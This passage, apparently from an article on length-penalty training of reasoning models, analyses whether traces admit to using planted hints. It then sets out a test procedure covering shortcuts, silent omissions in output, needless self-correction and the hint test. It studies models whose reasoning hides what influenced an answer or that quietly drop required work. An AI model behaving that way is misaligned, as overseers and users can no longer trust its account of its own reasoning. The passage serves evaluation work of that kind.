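The starting model may have already admitted to hints more often in its short responses, so training could have raised the admission rate just by making more responses short. The researchers checked this by applying the starting model's admission rate at each length to the length-trained model's mix of lengths. For the most strongly trained Qwen3-4B, the change in length could explain at most about 41% of the increase.

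They did not find out what caused the rest. Among the control run's responses of similar length, those that used "wait" more often were more likely to credit the hint. One speculative explanation is that a model sometimes goes back and forth between its own answer and the hinted one until it decides by citing the hint.

In a second test, the researchers followed each switched answer by asking the model directly whether the hint had been a significant influence, and separately asking it to confirm that it had not relied on the hint. A model that always said yes would get only half marks. When the trace had mentioned the hint, the length-trained model acknowledged the hint's influence more often than the starting model did. This remained true when both models read the same traces, written by the starting model, but in that case the length-trained model was interpreting another model's reasoning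 rather than reporting on its own decision.

Under either definition, the admission rate covers only answers that switched to the hinted option. Some of them would have switched without the hint, because a model can answer the same question differently on two attempts. In those cases, a trace that does not mention the hint is accurate. Repeating each question without a hint would show how often answers switch anyway. The set of switched answers can also differ between models, so a developer should compare admission rates on questions where both models switched.

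The published results favour length training under the stricter definition, which is the better test of whether a trace gives the hint as the reason. These results come from small models and one type of question, and the evidence does not support a general claim that length training makes traces more or less honest about hints.

### A test procedure

The following tests use the starting model, the control run and the length-trained model, with the same prompts for each.

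1. **Choose tasks with a tempting shortcut.** Each task should have a slow method that works and a quick one that often fails. Examples are finding planted errors in a long text, checking every row of a table against a rule, and testing whether a number is prime when its smallest factor is large. Vary the number of errors, and include some texts with none, so that a fixed guess doesn't score well.
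2. **Record the method as well as the result.** For a text with 50 paragraphs, count how many the trace actually examines. Include correct answers, because a shortcut that works on one text may fail on the next.
3. **Check the output for omissions.** Ask for a complete document or program after a small edit, then use a program to list any missing parts. Make two versions of each task, one in which the later parts need changes and one in which they don't, with the same amount of text after the edit. Record whether the answer tells the user that something is missing.
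4. **Repeat the failed tasks with an instruction to go through every item.** If the model then succeeds, it still has the skill, and a change to the prompt may be enough. If it fails, the developer will probably have to retrain it.
5. **Count doubt by category.** Report self-correction, hedging and knowledge gaps separately, per response and per 1,000 tokens. Then compare responses of similar length to the same problems.
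6. **Check whether the doubts were useful.** Take a sample and record how many came after a real error and how many led to its correction.
7. **If the product's users will read the traces, run the hint test.** Keep the hint in one position, repeat the questions without it, and report the three kinds of trace separately.

The sixth step can change how the developer interprets the result of the fifth. Suppose 100 responses from the control run contain 400 self-corrections, and 25% of them (100) follow a real error. Suppose 100 responses from the length-trained model contain 150 self-corrections, and 60% of them (90) follow a real error. Self-corrections have fallen by 63%, but those that follow a real error have fallen by only 10%. If the two models made similar numbers of errors, the length term mostly removed needless checking.

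If the share of useful self-corrections had stayed at 25%, only about 38 would remain. The developer should then look at the errors the length-trained model left uncorrected, and add a neutral cue such as "Wait, is that correct?" just after each one and after an equal number of correct steps. This would show how many errors the model can still fix and how many correct steps it would change to wrong ones.
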